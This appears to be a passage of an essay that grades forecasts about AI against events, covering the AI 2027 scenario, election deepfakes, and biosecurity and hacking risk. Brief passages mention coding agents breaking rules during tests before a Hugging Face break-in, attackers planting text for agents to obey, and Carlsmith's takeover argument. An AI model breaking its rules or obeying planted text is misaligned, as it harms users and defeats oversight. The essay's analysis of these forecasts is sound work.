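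The experts on climate technology were too optimistic. Their median forecast was that machines would take 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air in 2024. The median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The AI experts, who were a separate group, also expected their field to move fast, and they were right. Because the experts' optimism was correct for AI but not for climate technology, they and the superforecasters were equally accurate over all 38 questions. Neither group did better than a simple rule that extends the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

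The institute also found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy and their views of long-run risk. But the accuracy score combines forecasts about AI with forecasts about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so these correlations are weak evidence of whether people who are good at forecasting AI in particular worry more or less about it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes contests that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters again underestimated test scores by the widest margin. In the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

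### The grades of *AI 2027*

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in February 2026, assesses the project's own scenario, *AI 2027*. It gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. For example, the leading company in the scenario is worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, so the pace was about a third of what was predicted.

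The overall grade was about 65%. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, so the forecasters averaged within each category before combining the categories, to keep computing power from dominating. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

*AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. This was the scenario's worst miss on a benchmark. AI also sped up research less than the scenario assumed, mainly because the forecasters had overestimated how much it was helping at the start. The leading American company was at most two months ahead of its American rivals, instead of the predicted three to nine. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The grade for the time horizon forecast could be 0.66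 or 1.04, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. The lower figure seems fairer to readers, who could only see the graph.

The forecasters use the grade to stretch their timetable. In *AI 2027*, the takeoff fills the year 2027, which begins about 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65% of the pace,

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months,

so it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

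By August 2026 the AI 2027 team put the pace of real progress at 70–90% of the scenario's. Part of the rise may come from the choice of questions, since the August grade left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the missed one on SWE-bench. The team said its biggest error was expecting the public to be more preoccupied with AI than it was. The scenario also has China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't appear to have happened. AI 2027 has so far been more accurate about software than about institutions, and its ending depends heavily on institutions.

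In 2026, an independent tracker of 53 predictions from the scenario *AI 2027* listed 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four as behind. The other 22 were too early or too unclear to call. The 27 are about half of all the predictions, and nearly nine in ten of those with a verdict. Neither figure tests the scenario's distinctive prediction, an intelligence explosion in 2027, because until the end of 2026 the scenario mostly extends trends that many sceptics also expected to continue.

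### Who expected too little

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the public had expected the least progress, and AI experts had expected somewhat more, though still too little. Heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. If longer forecasts were off by the same factor, what they expected in two years would take two to six.

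AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He explains that he had set his early forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, when the faster one was correct. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on such a test is as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

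A group of enthusiasts did better. Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts that 421 people had made for the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, tasks from professional hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
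| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Half of these people expected human-level AI by 2030, but those who expected it later predicted the benchmarks just as well, if anything slightly better. The group's good results are therefore little evidence for the earlier date. Someone can predict a test score correctly and still think the test has little to do with replacing human workers. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, disagree about how closely the two are related. Erdil expects human-level AI to take decades, but not because he expects slow progress on benchmarks.

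The revenue figure is better evidence of what happened outside the laboratory. Many forecasters started from an outdated figure and assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Customers were adopting AI faster than even these optimistic forecasters expected. That supports the superintelligence forecast, since the revenue pays for more computing power. It also supports the first assumption of a neglect forecast, that organisations will rush to use AI, although it doesn't show that they used AI for work it couldn't do reliably.

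### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Few people have scored warnings of near-term harm in this way. Even the State of AI Report, a yearly review that publicly grades its own predictions, gives only a count of 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses for 2018 to 2025. Hits make up 48% of the total, but without probabilities nobody can tell how hard the questions were, or whether 48% is a good result.

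Researchers have checked one warning, about AI and elections, case by case. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world. CJR's *Mindless Reply* (2024) recalls a press panic in the spring of 2023 and a later analysis in which the Associated Press said AI could "perhaps threaten democracy itself". None of these warnings included a number, so a critic has to decide what would have counted as a correct forecast.

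Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a flood of effective misinformation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they examined every case that WIRED had collected from elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice used a clone of it to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used artificial presenters to avoid arrest. They estimated that making something similar without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the 39 deceptive cases. American fact-checkers had found seven times as many "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, as AI fakes.

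Kapoor and Narayanan were checking their own forecast, and their sample has an obvious gap because it can't include fakes that nobody detected. Another list, by the German Marshall Fund, had 133 entries and covered a somewhat longer period. Both totals are small for a year with so many elections, though neither measures how many votes the fakes changed. Still, the evidence is clearly against the predicted flood of fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute its absence to a lack of demand, arguing that a fake mostly persuades people who already agree with its message, and that these people don't need a good fake.

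*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation. Fact-checkers and other defenders expected hidden, deceptive deepfakes, but influencers and political consultants mostly used AI openly or to promote their own side, in order to limit their legal and reputational risks. If that is right, the forecast failed partly because those risks deterred people who might have deceived voters.

The review of the 78 cases also describes a harm that fits the neglect forecast better than deepfakes do. Chatbots often gave wrong answers to honest questions about elections, and users relied on them because nobody had made the chatbots' limits clear. This harm involved no propagandist and received much less attention beforehand. The number of voters misled is unknown.

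### Biological weapons and cybercrime

The survey that Epoch AI reviewed also asked whether the danger from OpenAI's models would move up a level during 2025 on the company's own scale. The median forecaster gave this a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act alone, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. A common way to score such forecasts, the Brier score, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, so that 0 is perfect and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Here the average is

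(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 ≈ 0.26,

no better than tossing a coin. Three questions are too few to judge anybody's skill, but most of the error came from the weapons question. Many forecasters doubted that a model could give real help to a person with only basic training.

Specialists also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problems. Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so in April 2025.

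Most of them were therefore wrong about ability by more than four years. Whether they were right about the harm is still unknown. No such epidemic has happened in the roughly 20 months since April 2025, but the chance of avoiding one over that period was 97.5% if the risk was 1.5% a year, and 99.5% if it was 0.3%. A year or two without an epidemic therefore can't show whether the risk rose fivefold or not at all.

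Forecasts about hacking show a similar split. Cybench scores rose faster than the enthusiasts expected. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in spring 2026, most of a year before the equivalent model appears in *AI 2027*. It is harder to say how much crime this has caused. Nobody can score LEAP's forecast of reported cybercrime losses for 2026 until the year's total is available, and even an exact match wouldn't show how much of the loss was due to AI.

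Willison's forecast of a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents runs out in January 2027. The best-known incident since he made it, the break-in at Hugging Face, matches the habit he was worried about, because OpenAI's staff had seen agents break the rules in May and June, nothing terrible had followed, and the tests went on. It doesn't match the worst case he described, because no attacker planted text for the agents to obey and no malicious code spread among programmers. Wooldridge's warning of a Hindenburg moment has no date, so the passage of time can't prove it wrong.

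### What "AI as Normal Technology" predicted

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that much of the error in such tasks comes from chance, and that skilled people are already close to the best possible performance.

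In the second quarter of 2025, AI was still far behind professionals at forecasting. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of AI forecasters with a team of professionals, and a score below zero means that the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the AI team scored −20.0 in that quarter, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. The last result had a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could be the better one. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) reports that in September an AI won the site's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

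The Forecasting Research Institute found in July 2026 that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its ForecastBench test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024 and that the institute has to extrapolate from them. This objection is serious for ForecastBench but less so for the Metaculus results, where people and machines answered the same questions at the same time. The superforecasters had again underestimated AI, though by less than other groups. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives their median date for AI to beat the benchmark as 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

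Taken literally, the forecasting prediction still holds, because AI has matched skilled people but not outperformed them. The reasoning behind it is that skilled people are near the limit that chance sets on accuracy, so AI should stall at about their level. The next year or two should be a good test of this, since AI pulling clearly ahead would show that they were not near the limit. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) points out that the best human forecasters now use AI themselves, which complicates the test. If a "team with simple tools" may include a language model that does a week of research in half an hour, the prediction becomes almost impossible to refute.

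The claim about persuasion has had no comparable test. Francesco Salvi and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4, when it had personal details about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. But people risk nothing by changing their minds in a debate, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected evidence from settings with so little at stake, including experiments where the most a person could lose was a £20 bonus. The survey that Epoch AI reviewed might have helped, since it included a question about whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion, but the company dropped the category and the question went unanswered.

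The essay's broader expectation of slow economic change has held up so far. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, argues that people who predicted rapid progress were right, but that the growth and job losses that should follow have not appeared. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment. But he and most other forecasters had not expected one by now, so this result doesn't favour Narayanan and Kapoor over them. Adoption was faster than expected on one direct measure, with AI assisting with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had predicted 4%.

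According to a comment under *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would revise his view significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26. That period is nearly over, and the two sides will probably disagree about the result because they have no agreed test of "fairly general-purpose".

### From test scores to catastrophe

Accurate forecasts of test scores support the first step in an argument like Carlsmith's but provide little evidence about the others. Even certainty about that step, that people can build highly capable AI that makes plans, would raise his overall probability only from about 5% to about 8%. A much higher estimate would require evidence about what goals AI systems will have and whether people will stop them, and FrontierMath scores don't provide it.

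Benchmarks are even less useful for judging a neglect forecast, since it doesn't depend on AI improving. Predictions of how many errors reviewers miss, or how quickly an agency repairs a known fault, would be more relevant, but hardly anyone has made dated forecasts of either. Anyone who was right about deepfakes has shown some understanding of how voters and propagandists behave. That may help in forecasting other kinds of misinformation, but probably not problems with hospital software.

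Forecasters can also do well on one kind of question and worse on a similar kind. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems had forecast significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, than on ordinary ones. Human forecasters may have the same weakness, and a track record on ordinary questions would not reveal it. This matters for forecasts of catastrophe because nearly all of them are conditional on what governments and companies do.

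### Warnings that people act on

A forecast of harm can look wrong because people believed it and acted to prevent the harm. Before the 2024 American election, Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering questions about it. After a fake call in President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary, the Federal Communications Commission fined the person responsible $6 million. Both steps may have prevented later harm, but a count of deepfakes wouldn't show whether they did.

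Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 40% chance if nobody acts and 5% if people do, while another gives it 5% either way. If people act and no disaster happens, that doesn't favor either forecast, because both gave that outcome a 95% chance, although the second forecaster will look vindicated. The biosecurity experts gave both figures. They thought that screening orders for synthetic DNA and adding safeguards to AI models would cut the yearly risk of an epidemic from 1.5% to 0.4%. Most people who warn of harm give only the risk if nobody acts, and can claim afterwards that the warning worked.

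Comparing places that took precautions with places that didn't can sometimes test whether the precautions prevented a predicted harm. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes, and an Indian fact-checker reviewed about ten times as many cheap fakes as deepfakes. An American regulator's fines can't explain that. The low cost of ordinary fakery explains it better, so precautions were probably not the main reason the predicted flood of deepfakes never came. This comparison is much harder to make for biological weapons, because an epidemic that started where nobody took precautions would spread to other places.
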